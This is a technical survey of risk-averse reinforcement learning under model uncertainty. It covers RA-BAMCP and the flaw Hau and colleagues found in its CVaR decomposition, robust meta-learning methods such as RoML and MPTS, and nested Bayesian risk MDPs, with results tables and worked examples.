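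Proposition 3 states that this procedure will, with high probability, eventually propose a move as close to optimal as desired. The proof has a gap because it relies on a theorem about functions in a particular space associated with the Gaussian process. Rigter and colleagues show that functions in this space can come arbitrarily close to the true value function, but this does not imply that the value function is in the space. The theorem also requires an exploration weight that grows during the search, whereas the experiments kept it at 2.

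Before each real step, the agent runs a new search from its current position, using 100,000 simulations for the first decision and 25,000 for each later one. The search returns the adversary's best move as well as the agent's, because the agent needs the adversary's move to update y for the state it actually reaches.

The adversary also restricts the choice of prior. BAMCP, the risk-neutral planner that RA-BAMCP extends, draws one model at the start of each simulation and never has to compute a posterior. RA-BAMCP has to compute the posterior at every chance node, because the permitted factors depend on the transition probabilities averaged over the posterior. It therefore needs a prior that is quick to update. Unlike RAMCP, it does not need a finite list of models.

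### Betting and driving

Rigter and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small problems. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and bets 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at each of six stages, but never more than it has. It wins or loses the amount it bets, and its return is its final amount of money. It doesn't know the probability of winning, which has a beta prior with parameters 10/11 and 1/11. The prior's mean is 0.91, but most of its weight is near 0 and 1, so a single loss lowers the agent's estimate to 0.45.

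In the navigation task, a car crosses a road network within ten steps. It receives a reward of 80 on arrival and loses 1 per unit of travel time. Each section of road is fast, medium or slow. A highway section takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, with an average of 4.25 under the prior, and a lane takes 7, 7 or 8, with an average of 7.17. Main roads and streets fall between these two. The car starts with a Dirichlet prior for each type of road and updates it as it drives. One slow highway section raises the probability that the next will be slow from 17 to 41 per cent.

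They ran 2,000 episodes per method and drew the true model from the prior each time. The table gives the CVaR of the actual returns, with each cautious method set to the ε in the column heading:

| Method | Betting, ε = 0.2 | Betting, ε = 0.03 | Roads, ε = 0.2 | Roads, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 20.09 | 9.98 | 27.76 | 23.51 |
| RA-BAMCP with random adversary moves | 18.39 | 8.24 | 26.84 | 16.06 |
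| Value iteration on the Bayes-adaptive MDP | 20.77 | 10.00 | not run | not run |
| Value iteration on the average model | 19.33 | 0.00 | 20.42 | 20.65 |
| Policy gradient | 19.85 | 2.90 | 24.70 | 23.92 |
| BAMCP (risk-neutral) | 17.07 | 0.00 | 21.46 | 5.56 |

At ε = 0.2, RA-BAMCP improved on BAMCP but had an average return about a fifth lower. The mean fell from 59.36 to 46.84 in the betting game and from 50.16 to 38.33 on the roads. The road result is clear, since the standard errors are below 0.5. In the betting game they are about 1, so the lead over BAMCP is only about two standard errors of the difference, and the four cautious methods (leaving out the version with random moves) are indistinguishable. An agent that never bets scores exactly 10 at every tail fraction, and RA-BAMCP had a mean of 10.00 in the betting game at ε = 0.03, so it hardly bet at all.

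The policy gradient method scored 23.92 on the roads at ε = 0.03, slightly higher than RA-BAMCP's 23.51, a gap of about two standard errors. However, it took more than ten hours to train and was unreliable, doing poorly in the betting game at ε = 0.03 and falling well behind on the roads at ε = 0.2. Rigter and colleagues attribute this to local optima.

Planning with the average model treats repeated events as independent, which is why it failed both here and in Chen and Bowling's experiment. It gives two losses in a row a probability of 0.8 per cent, while the probability under the prior is 5 per cent. This difference is decisive at ε = 0.03, where the method lost everything throughout the tail. On the roads at ε = 0.2, its tail was no better than BAMCP's, which ignores risk but learns about the roads as it goes.

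Bayesian optimisation mattered most in the far tail. A version that chose the adversary's moves at random was given twice as many simulations, to make the computing time comparable, but its CVaR on the roads at ε = 0.03 was 16.06, against 23.51 with Bayesian optimisation. Its mean return was higher, at 36.92 against 29.56. When the search misses the adversary's best moves, the agent is less cautious than ε requires.

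RA-BAMCP took 18 seconds per episode in the betting game at ε = 0.03 and 79 at ε = 0.2. On the roads it took 256 and 205 seconds. BAMCP took 13.5 seconds for betting and 74 for the roads. Value iteration took 8,620 seconds on the betting game, but it only has to run once, and its result can then be used for any number of episodes. At 79 seconds per episode, RA-BAMCP's total computing time exceeds value iteration's after about 110 episodes and reaches about 44 hours for the 2,000 test episodes. RA-BAMCP has the advantage when the problem is too large for value iteration or the agent will act only a few times.

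The comparison includes no method that is cautious about the model alone, such as RAMCP, so it cannot measure how much the agent gains by also guarding against chance. It also doesn't test robustness to a wrong prior, the main subject of the RAMCP experiments, because every test model came from the agent's own prior.

### An agent that can see the adversary's move

Hau and colleagues proved that the construction of Chow, Tamar and colleagues can overstate the best achievable CVaR. Their example has two equally likely starting states and ε = 0.5. In state A, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In state B, the agent has no choice and receives 10.

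An agent that takes the gamble has a CVaR of (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes is exactly state A, and its CVaR is 0. Choosing at random gives a value in between, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

In the game, the adversary changes the probability of state A from 0.5 to some q, up to 1. The remaining tail fraction in state A is then y = 0.5 × (q/0.5) = q. At y = 0.6, the gamble has a tail value of (0.4 × (−50) + 0.2 × 100) / 0.6 = 0, the same as the sure payment. The agent prefers the sure payment when y is smaller and the gamble when y is larger. If the adversary makes state A certain (y = 1), the agent takes the gamble for its mean of 40. The adversary therefore chooses q = 0.6, and the value of the game is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. No policy achieves this value. Dividing y into finer steps does not help, because 4 is the exact value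 of the game.

The mistake is to let the agent's action depend on y. The adversary is only a device for calculating CVaR. To evaluate a policy, one fixes what the agent would do in state A and then finds the worst reweighting for that behaviour. In the game, however, the agent observes the reweighting before acting and adjusts to it.

Random choice closed the gap in RAMCP, but it does not here, because the total-return objective counts the agent's random draw as part of chance and so lets the adversary reweight it. An agent that gambled 10 per cent of the time would get at least 4 if the adversary had to fix q without seeing the draw, but the true CVaR of this policy is −1.4.

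The example involves one known MDP, but it applies to RA-BAMCP too. An ordinary MDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP whose prior gives a single model probability 1. The history then carries no information about the model, and the averaged transition probabilities are simply those of the model. If Proposition 2 held for every prior, it would hold for this one. (Rigter and colleagues assume a fixed starting state, which requires only an extra first step with a single action.)

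Hau and colleagues list the paper among those affected and say it extends the decomposition without proof. The paper gives a proof in an appendix, but the proof treats the policy as fixed while the adversary's choices vary. In the game, those choices change y, which can change the agent's actions. Proposition 1 does not have this problem, since it evaluates a given policy whose actions depend only on the history. Hau and colleagues confirm that the step-by-step decomposition is correct for a fixed policy of this kind. Proposition 2 would also be true if the agent could not see y, but nodes with the same history and different values of y would then have to share an action, so the search could no longer solve each node separately.

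### When the game's value is too high

The game gives the wrong value in the first example, and Hau and colleagues' other example shows that it can also lead to the wrong action. Again ε is 0.5 and there are two equally likely starting states, one of which pays 200. In the other state, the agent can take a sure 0, a moderate gamble that pays −100 or 400 with equal probability, or a larger gamble. The moderate gamble is best, with a CVaR of (0.25 × (−100) + 0.25 × 200) / 0.5 = 50. But the game has a value of 100 and leads the agent to choose the sure 0 or the larger gamble, both of which have a true CVaR of 0.

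The adversary in this game leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so y is still 0.5 when the agent chooses. At that tail fraction, the moderate gamble is worth −100, less than the sure 0. The real danger of taking the sure 0 is that the worst half of outcomes is all zeros. An adversary could exploit this by making the first state certain, but y would then be 1 and the agent would switch to the larger gamble. This possible switch deters the adversary in the game but does not protect the agent in reality. Hau and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit, because it grows with the stakes of the larger gamble, and that the failure can occur at any ε strictly between 0 and 1.

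Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when the game gives a correct value. They prove that, for deterministic policies, the game's value for a policy is never below its true CVaR. The two are equal exactly when it is possible to assign a value of y to every history so that three conditions hold for some reweighting that produces the true CVaR:

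- At the end of the episode, y equals ε times the factor by which the reweighting changed the probability of that history.
- At every earlier point, y equals the average of its possible next values, weighted by the original transition probabilities.
- A policy that reads these values of y takes the actions that the history contains.

The policy that takes the sure 0 in the example fails this test. In its true worst case, the probability of the first state doubles, so y must be 1 at the end of that history. Nothing random happens after the start, so y must already be 1 when the agent chooses. But the game's policy takes the sure 0 only when y is at most 0.5, which contradicts this requirement.

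A policy that ignores y meets the third condition automatically, and its game value always equals its true CVaR. The game value is also correct for some policies that use y. Godbout and Durand show that taking the moderate gamble when y is at least 0.5 and the sure 0 otherwise has a game value of 50, which is its true CVaR and the best achievable. The algorithm does not choose this policy because another has an inflated value of 100. RA-BAMCP has this problem in general. Its state includes the history, so the best policy can ignore y, but a search for the highest value tends to find policies whose game values are too high.

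Godbout and Durand prove that sometimes no single policy over states and values of y is optimal for every initial tail fraction, although the construction had seemed to offer one. In the same example, the best choice is the sure 0 at ε = 0.25, the moderate gamble at ε = 0.5 and the larger gamble at ε = 0.75. In all three cases y is 0.5 when the agent chooses, so one policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each tail fraction of interest.

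The results in the table are still valid measurements. Rigter and colleagues calculated them from the returns the agents actually received, so an error in the search's estimates cannot inflate them. The results show that RA-BAMCP is a useful heuristic on these two problems, but not that it is close to optimal. The paper calls its betting results near-optimal, but the value iteration it used as a benchmark on the Bayes-adaptive MDP relies on the same faulty decomposition.

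*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022), a doctoral thesis examined in January 2023, reprints Proposition 2 unchanged. It came out before Hau and colleagues' result, though it does correct a mistaken claim of exactness in another of its papers, on minimax regret. It also reports that the value iteration benchmark used only 20 points for y, which is a further source of error. Godbout and Durand still list RA-BAMCP among the methods built on the decomposition, and leave an exact version for a single tail fraction to future work.

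### Replacing the budget with a threshold

The threshold form of CVaR avoids the problem because it uses two maximisations, whose order does not matter, and no adversary. With z = 200 in the three-action example, the moderate gamble falls short of z by 300 with probability 0.25. That is an average shortfall of 75, which gives 200 − 75/0.5 = 50. The sure 0 falls short by 200 with probability 0.5, an average shortfall of 100, which gives 0. The agent picks the moderate gamble, and the value is correct.

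Godbout and Durand still see a practical reason to keep y. It always lies between 0 and 1, whereas accumulated reward can take any value and is harder to divide into a grid. This advantage matters little in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the state already contains the full history of states and actions. The rewards are a known function of these, so the history determines the accumulated reward. For a fixed z, the agent can therefore minimise the expected shortfall in the original Bayes-adaptive MDP, with no extra variable.

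BAMCP can do this without an adversary in the tree. It can again draw one model per simulation without computing posteriors, so it avoids the restriction on priors that Rigter and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. The agent keeps the same z throughout the episode, so replanning after each step does not change its objective. Its errors are also safer, because a badly chosen z makes the formula underestimate the policy's true CVaR, whereas the budget game can overestimate it.

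This approach requires an outer search over the threshold z, with a new planning problem for each value. That would take little computation in the betting game, because the agent's belief depends only on how many bets it has won and lost, and its money is always a whole number from 0 to 70. The best threshold is one of the possible returns, so there are only 71 to try. Backward induction for each would give the exact optimum, and we could then calculate how far RA-BAMCP's 20.09 falls below it.

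## Robust meta-learning: a policy that adapts, trained on the hardest tasks

RAMCP and RA-BAMCP search a tree of possible histories, which limits them to short episodes. Instead of searching, meta-reinforcement learning trains a neural network with memory on many environments, called tasks, until it can identify which one it is in and act accordingly. Most meta-learning algorithms maximise the average return over all tasks. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) maximise the average over only the fraction of tasks with the lowest returns.

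### Tasks as environment models

Each task is an environment model, and the task distribution D serves as the prior. In each round of training, the agent plays a meta-rollout, which consists of several consecutive episodes of one task drawn from D. The agent is not told which task it has. Its policy chooses actions based on the current state and the history of states, actions and rewards, including those from earlier episodes. The aim is the model-tail objective, with tasks in place of models and the average return per episode in place of R.

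At ε = 1, the best policy of this kind is Bayes-optimal for the prior D. The network never applies Bayes' rule, but it gets more reward if it responds differently to histories that point to different tasks, so training moves it towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. VariBAD, one of the two meta-learners that Greenberg and colleagues build on, compresses the history into a short vector that captures the task's transitions and rewards, and uses this vector in place of the posterior. For smaller ε, the best policy is Bayes-optimal for a tilted version of D, as in RAMCP.

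### The gradient theorem

Ordinary CVaR policy gradients, which take the tail over episodes, need one particular baseline. Suppose an agent in a known environment chooses between a safe action with reward 2 and a gamble with reward 1 or 9, each equally likely, and gambles a tenth of the time. At ε = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes is half failed gambles and half safe choices, so the CVaR is 1.5. Gambling less would raise the CVaR, because its derivative with respect to the gambling probability is −5.

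The gamble makes up half of the tail but only a tenth of the agent's choices. All the returns are positive, so an update on the tail without a baseline makes the gamble more likely, with an estimated derivative of +3.9. Subtracting the ε-quantile, which is 2, gives the correct derivative, −5. Subtracting the mean return of 2.3 gives −6.3, which has the right sign but the wrong size. Modern algorithms use a learned baseline, called a critic, which biases the gradient in this setting.

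Greenberg and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when the tail is taken over tasks. Their Theorem 1, with a factor of 1/ε that the printed version leaves out, is

∇CVaR_ε = (1/ε) ∫ D(τ) [ ∫ (x − b) ∇P(x | τ, π) dx ] dτ, over the worst ε share of tasks

where P(x | τ, π) is the density of the return in task τ and b is any baseline that does not depend on the policy's parameters. The proof relies on two facts:

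- The policy cannot change the probability of a task. A small change in the policy may move tasks into or out of the tail, but those tasks all have values at the threshold, so exchanging them has no first-order effect on CVaR.
- Within a task, the inner integral covers every return, good or bad. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and b cancels out. In an ordinary CVaR gradient, the integral stops at the quantile and b does not cancel.

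The theorem assumes that the return within each task has a continuous distribution and that the policy's expected return varies continuously with the task. It also requires that no group of tasks with positive probability ties exactly at the threshold, a condition Greenberg and colleagues do not state. A finite list of tasks usually breaks this condition. The baseline still cancels then, but the last task in the tail needs a fractional weight.

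The paper's first algorithm, CVaR-ML, runs M meta-rollouts in each task, ranks the tasks by average return and passes all the rollouts from the worst ones to an existing meta-learner. The experiments used M = 1, so ranking tasks meant ranking single meta-rollouts. EPOpt selects episodes the same way, and CVaR-ML then has the same bias. If every task were the gambling problem above, the correct gradient under the theorem would be that of the mean return, but CVaR-ML with M = 1 would still train on the lowest-return rollouts, including the failed gambles.

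### RoML, step by step

CVaR-ML also discards most of its rollouts, as EPOpt does. The second algorithm, Robust Meta RL (RoML), keeps them all and draws hard tasks more often. It needs control over which tasks come up in training, and a family of distributions D_φ that includes D. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Draw N tasks, a share ν of them from D and the rest from the current D_φ.
2. Run one meta-rollout in each task.
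3. Pass all N meta-rollouts to the underlying meta-learner, which updates the policy as usual.
4. Give each task drawn from D_φ the weight D(τ)/D_φ(τ) and each task drawn from D a weight of 1, and use these weights to estimate the ε-quantile of returns under D.
5. Set a cut-off at that quantile or at the β-quantile of the unweighted batch, whichever is higher.
6. Refit φ by weighted maximum likelihood to the tasks at or below the cut-off.

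Steps 4 to 6 are the cross-entropy method, a technique for sampling rare events. A batch of 40 tasks from D contains only about two from the worst 5 per cent, too few to fit a distribution. So RoML, with β = 0.2, first fits its sampling distribution to the worst fifth of the batch. The next batch is harder, and its worst fifth is harder still, so the sampler reaches the worst 5 per cent in stages.

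The weights affect only the sampler. If the meta-learner used them too, they would cancel the over-sampling, and the meta-learner would again maximise the mean under D. RoML is therefore a risk-neutral learner with a harder training distribution. In RAMCP's terms, the sampler is the adversary and the meta-learner is the agent. RAMCP had to average over rounds to converge, while RoML keeps its latest policy. Greenberg and colleagues do not prove that RoML's sampler and meta-learner converge together.

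The meta-learner receives every rollout, so selection by luck does not bias its update. Luck still affects the sampler, which may select a task with occasional disasters over one with steadily poor returns. The network also learns to infer tasks as if the tilted distribution were the true one. This suits the model-tail objective when the designer does not know the value of a task parameter. If the parameter is instead random with known odds, the agent learns the wrong odds. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for training curricula in general.

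The update follows the CVaR gradient only if D_φ matches the tail, and simple families match it poorly. In most of their robot tests, Greenberg and colleagues rescale each task parameter to lie between 0 and 1, take D to be uniform, and choose D_φ from the family Beta(2φ, 2 − 2φ). If the hardest 5 per cent of tasks are at one end of the range, the best fit draws about 52 per cent of its tasks from that end. When a fifth of the batch comes from D, these tasks make up about 43 per cent of the batch. If the hardest tasks are split equally between the two ends, the best fit is the uniform distribution, which is D itself, so RoML has no effect.

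### Results and their cost to the mean

In a small navigation problem, the agent can reach its goal over a short bridge or by a longer path. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and its intensity varies between tasks. At ε = 0.01, plain VariBAD learned to cross the bridge and occasionally fell off, while CVaR-ML and RoML took the long path. RoML learned faster than CVaR-ML. Once its agent avoided the bridge, rain no longer affected the return, and the sampler drifted back towards D.

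The main tests use simulated robots that have to run or walk. Tasks differ in target speed or position, in body mass, or in several physical properties at once. Greenberg and colleagues set ε = 0.05, kept the settings of the underlying meta-learners (VariBAD and PEARL), trained each method 30 times and tested it on 1,000 tasks. Seven of the 18 comparisons are:

| Robot and varying property | Meta-learner | CVaR, plain | CVaR, RoML | Mean, plain | Mean, RoML |
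|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mass | VariBAD | 1072 | 1259 | 1558 | 1581 |
| HalfCheetah, body | VariBAD | 835 | 935 | 1616 | 1582 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | VariBAD | −202 | −184 | −82 | −95 |
| Humanoid, mass | VariBAD | 1283 | 1378 | 1645 | 1580 |
| Ant, goal | VariBAD | −500 | −454 | −229 | −224 |
| HalfCheetah, mass | PEARL | 1115 | 1186 | 1726 | 1553 |
| HalfCheetah, body | PEARL | 800 | 808 | 1655 | 1437 |

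RoML had the higher CVaR in all 18 comparisons, although the smallest gain was from 1,140 to 1,141. The mean fell in 13 of them. The fall was usually small with VariBAD, but with PEARL it could be much larger than the gain in CVaR. In the last PEARL row, CVaR rose by 1 per cent and the mean fell by 13 per cent.

CVaR-ML did not learn in any HalfCheetah environment. When mass varied, its CVaR was 38 and its mean was 113. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that its effective batch was too small, and bias from ranking single rollouts is another possible cause. They also tried a simple sampler that selected the five worst of the first 100 tasks and used those for the rest of training. It did about as well as plain VariBAD in one environment and worse in three, so it matters that RoML's sampler keeps adjusting as the policy changes.

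*Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reran RoML on the last two environments in the table. RoML raised PEARL's CVaR from 1,118 to 1,197 with varying mass and from 847 to 855 with varying body properties, close to the original gains of 71 and 8.

### Predicting which tasks will be hard

To train on B tasks from the worst ε share, exact selection has to run B/ε tasks and keep only the worst B. It discards one task for each one kept at ε = 0.5, nine at 0.1 and 19 at 0.05. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) avoid these extra runs with MPTS, the method introduced in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*. MPTS trains a small network on past results to predict the policy's loss from a task's parameters. In each round, it scores a pool of candidate tasks by predicted loss plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the agent runs only the B tasks with the highest scores.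 Because MPTS selects tasks before running them, luck in a rollout doesn't affect whether that rollout is used for training.

The exact-selection method in their comparison runs 2B tasks and keeps half, so MPTS halves the number of rollouts, though it reduces running time by less. On Walker2dVel, a walking task with varying target speeds, *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact selection took 1.34 times as long as ordinary training and MPTS took 1.07 times as long.

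The predictions are rough. Their correlation with the true results stayed near 0.4 in a robot-arm task, and in Lunar Lander, where the engine's strength varies, it peaked above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. A larger pool should allow a smaller tail fraction with almost no extra computation, but on Walker2dVel performance collapsed with a pool of 8B because the chosen tasks were nearly all alike. Qu and colleagues fix this by also rewarding distance between the chosen tasks, which lets them use a pool of 64B. Measured in training steps, their method reached ordinary training's best average return 2.4 times as fast on a pushing task and 1.3 times as fast on Lunar Lander. With PEARL at ε = 0.05, it had a CVaR of 1,296 with varying mass and 993 with varying body properties, well above RoML's.

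The predictor also lags behind, since it learns how hard tasks were for the previous policy. Wang and colleagues prove that an update probably preserves the ranking if the learning rate is small relative to the smallest gap in loss between any two tasks. In a large pool that gap is tiny, so the condition is very strict. Wen and colleagues instead train the predictor to forecast the next batch's losses from the current batch. Their tail returns at ε = 0.1 were:

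| Training method | Walker2dVel | Lunar Lander | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tasks | −34.2 | 185.5 | −31.1 |
| Exact selection | −26.0 | 96.8 | −26.5 |
| MPTS | −27.9 | 251.8 | −33.2 |
| Forecasting the next batch | −1.5 | 265.8 | −27.8 |

Forecasting was clearly better on Walker2dVel, where the differences among the other three methods were within noise. Exact selection did worse than ordinary training on Lunar Lander, even on the tail. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure and attribute it to exact selection repeatedly choosing tasks that no policy can solve.

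Developers of language models use similar predictors to choose training prompts. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the predictor matched a method that tests every candidate prompt, using only 21 per cent as many rollouts. In *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the method tracks whether the model always, sometimes or never fails a prompt. Both methods save rollouts, but they look for prompts of middling difficulty rather than optimising a tail, because a prompt that the model always fails gives the usual training algorithm no gradient.

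### A chosen distribution and a fitted one

RoML assumes that D is known. In the mass experiments, Greenberg and colleagues chose D themselves, multiplying the robot's mass by a factor between 0.5 and 2, uniform on a logarithmic scale. If heavy robots are the hardest, the hardest 5 per cent have factors above 1.87. With an upper limit of 4 instead of 2, they would have factors above 3.6, and the original range would exclude all of them. A posterior depends much less on such choices once there are data. After one accurate weighing, its tail lies close to the robot's measured mass under either range.

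A designer can also choose a bad D without noticing. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes walking robots that are trained with a range of ground friction that is too high and learn to rely on grip that the real floor does not provide. The designer cannot detect the error from returns in simulation, because the simulated robot walks well. A smaller ε does not help if the true friction is outside the range.

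D can also describe a real population. Greenberg and colleagues mention a company whose product works badly for 10 per cent of its clients. Here the tail is the worst-served clients, and learning about one client is no reason to change D. An agent that serves a single client can still use its memory to infer what kind of client it has. But training computes the tail once, over D, and the agent does not recompute it over its updated beliefs.

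## Bayesian risk MDPs: applying the tail at every step

RoML computes its tail over a task distribution that stays fixed throughout an episode. Lin and colleagues instead take a new tail at every step, over the models the agent still thinks plausible. Their Bayesian risk MDP (BR-MDP) uses the nested objective, which backward induction can solve. But the agent judges each step separately, so it can overlook that a model that is bad now will be good later.

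### The recursion

Lin and colleagues describe the environment by a known function of the state, the action and a random quantity ξ:

s′ = g(s, a, ξ)

At each step, ξ is drawn from a distribution that depends on the model m, and only m is unknown. In an inventory problem, for example, ξ could be the day's demand and m the average demand. The agent sees ξ and updates its posterior over m. The paper uses costs c instead of rewards, so the agent minimises the nested objective and the tail is the highest ε share of costs.

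To evaluate an action, the agent computes its expected cost under each model, including the value of the state and posterior it will reach, then averages the worst ε share of these costs across models. The agent doesn't need to remember its accumulated cost or how it reached its current beliefs. Rigter and colleagues note that, by contrast, a policy that optimises the tail of the total return may have to depend on the history even when the model is known.

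In this formulation, the agent's actions don't affect how much it learns. The distribution of ξ doesn't depend on the action, and the agent always sees ξ, so a gambler who bets nothing learns as much as one who bets heavily. The agent therefore never has to decide, as the statistician does, whether to pay for another toss.

Lin and colleagues chose the nested form for time consistency, so that the agent never has a reason to change its plan. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, point out that whether a policy is time consistent depends on which risk measures the agent uses to evaluate it at later steps.

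CVaR applied once, over models, has no comparable recursion on states. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study risk measures that depend only on the distribution of a policy's expected return over models and never rank a higher return below a lower one. They prove that, of these measures, only the worst case and the best case satisfy the usual recursion on states alone when the model is fixed. The mean also satisfies it if a new model is drawn at every step.

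The recursion fails for CVaR because it requires the risks of independent quantities to add up. In the earlier two-bridge example, each bridge has a CVaR of −10, but the two together have a CVaR of −11 rather than the −20 that adding them would give. Adding the posterior to the state makes the recursion work for the mean under a fixed model, but not for a single CVaR. Nested measures have a recursion, though Benyamine and colleagues warn that these measures are harder to interpret.

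The BR-MDP still averages over random outcomes within each model. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control and Markov* (2024) replaces that average with a second risk measure, so an agent can set its caution about random outcomes separately from its caution about which model is correct.

### Hedges across time

Suppose two models are equally likely and ε = 0.5. Model 1 gives a reward of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, while model 2 gives 0 and then 1. The agent has no decisions to make. Its total reward is 1 under either model, so the model-tail value is 1.

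The nested value depends on what the agent learns between the steps. If it learns nothing, perhaps because it sees both rewards only at the end, the models are still equally likely at the second step. The worst half of the posterior is then model 1, which gives a reward of 0. At the first step the worst half is model 2, which also gives 0, so the nested value is 0. If the agent sees the first reward, it knows which model is true. A reward of 1 is followed by 0, and a reward of 0 by 1, so the total is 1 under either model and the nested value is 1.

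Partial learning gives a value in between. Suppose the agent doesn't see the first reward but gets a signal that identifies the model correctly 80 per cent of the time. The tail value of the second reward is 0 after a signal for model 1 and 0.6 after a signal for model 2, the same as after good news in the earlier prize example. Model 2 is the worse model at the first step, and under it the agent gets the signal for model 2 with probability 0.8, so the nested value is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

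If the agent must choose between this plan and a guaranteed total of 0.1, and will learn nothing between the steps, it takes the 0.1 under the nested objective, even though the plan yields a total of 1 under either model. The nested objective doesn't account for how rewards at different steps offset each other across models, unless the agent learns something between the steps that reveals the offset.

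The difference arises because the adversary in RAMCP chooses one tilted prior for the whole episode, while the nested adversary chooses again at every step. No single prior can bring the total below 1, but the nested adversary can make model 2 certain for the first reward and model 1 certain for the second. The recursion treats the model as fixed when updating the posterior, but lets the adversary switch models when computing the tail.

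*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a similar contrast for randomness within a known model. With CVaR at every step, the adversary can multiply the probability of each next state by at most 1/ε, and this limit applies to each state and action separately. A single CVaR links the adversary's choices across steps and states, which makes the optimisation harder.

The limits at each step also multiply. At ε = 0.6, the nested adversary can raise a probability by a factor of up to 1.67 at one step, so over six steps it can raise the probability of a whole history by a factor of up to 1.67⁶, or about 21. A single tail would need an ε below 0.05 to allow that much. The adversary often can't reach this bound, because it can only reweight models, and reweighting has little effect once the posterior is concentrated. Still, a six-step nested problem with ε = 0.6 may be much more cautious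 than it looks.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an extreme case with known probabilities, in which a nested agent that applies ε = 0.1 at every step accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) explains how an agent that optimises one CVaR from the start avoids this. It behaves like a nested agent whose tail fraction changes with what has happened so far, much as y changes in RA-BAMCP.

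Even so, nesting does not always add caution. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, show that when probabilities are known, repeating the same tail average can give either a higher or a lower estimate of risk than applying it once. The repeated version is always at least as pessimistic as the single tail average if its last step uses the worst case instead. They also report that managers they spoke to felt that repeated risk measures could be "overly conservative". That impression can be wrong for a particular problem, as in the earlier example of a prize and a signal, where the nested value was 0.12 and the model-tail value was 0.

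### A more pessimistic number

Lin and colleagues argue for nesting using the earlier inequality that a policy's nested cost is at least as high as its cost under a single-tail benchmark. They then say this shows that the single tail "always yields a higher total expect cost", which is the reverse of what they derived. Their benchmark also differs from the model-tail objective.

Even if correct, an inequality of this kind compares the scores that two criteria give to one policy. Showing that nested policies perform better would require comparing two policies on the same criterion. In the choice between the hedge and the sure 0.1, the nested value of the hedge is lower than its model-tail value, consistent with the inequality, yet the nested agent makes the worse choice under both models. On the model-tail objective, a nested policy can at best tie with the policy that optimises that objective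 directly.

A nested policy could still do better on some other measure, such as its cost in the true environment when the prior is wrong, but showing this would take experiments or a different proof. Not all later work keeps the nested form. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a risk measure once, over the posterior, to a loss that can be any convex function of how often the policy visits each state and action.

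### Thresholds and α-functions

The exact recursion requires a value for every state and every posterior, but posterior probabilities vary continuously, so Lin and colleagues' exact method rounds them to multiples of 0.1. This leaves 3,003 possible posteriors for each state with six candidate models and 8,008 with seven. Their faster method avoids this grid by using an idea from partially observable MDPs, in which the agent cannot see the state and holds a belief about it instead.

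In such a problem, any fixed plan has an expected cost in each hidden state. The function that lists these costs is called an α-function (unrelated to the risk level α). The plan's cost under a belief is the average of its α-function over that belief, so the best achievable cost is the lowest of these averages over all plans. In a BR-MDP, the unknown model plays the role of the hidden state. The threshold form of CVaR, restated for costs, expresses the tail using an average too.

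Once the threshold u is fixed, only an expected value remains. But the number of α-functions grows very quickly, because a plan must specify what to do after every possible observation. If there are K functions at the next step, there are A · K^X at the current one, where A is the number of actions and X is the number of values ξ can take. For a game with five possible bets and two outcomes, working backwards from the last round gives 5, 125, 78,125 and then about 30 billion functions. The thresholds add a further choice at each step.

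Lin and colleagues keep only one function per action:

α_t(s, m) = u_t + (1/ε) · ( E[c | m] − u_t + min over a′ of E[ α_{t+1}(s′, m) | m ] )⁺

This formula simplifies the exact recursion. It uses one threshold u_t at each step, regardless of the state and posterior. The next action a′ cannot respond to the latest observation, which tends to raise the estimated cost. But the formula chooses a′ separately for each model, as if the agent would know the true model by then, which tends to lower it. The formula also keeps the same model m for the next step, where the exact recursion would take a new tail.

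The algorithm then searches for good thresholds:

1. Start with a guess for u₀, u₁, …, one for each step.
2. Work backwards from the last step, computing the α-functions for every action.
3. Average the first step's functions over the prior and take the lowest result as the estimated cost.
4. Calculate how this cost changes with each threshold, move the thresholds in the direction that lowers it, and repeat.

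Lin and colleagues prove that the estimated cost is convex in the thresholds if, for every ξ, the cost and the transition function g are jointly convex in the state and action. Gradient descent then cannot get stuck at a local minimum. However, the proof takes a minimum over actions, which preserves convexity only if the actions form a continuous range. The actions in both of the paper's experiments are whole numbers, so the theorem does not cover those experiments.

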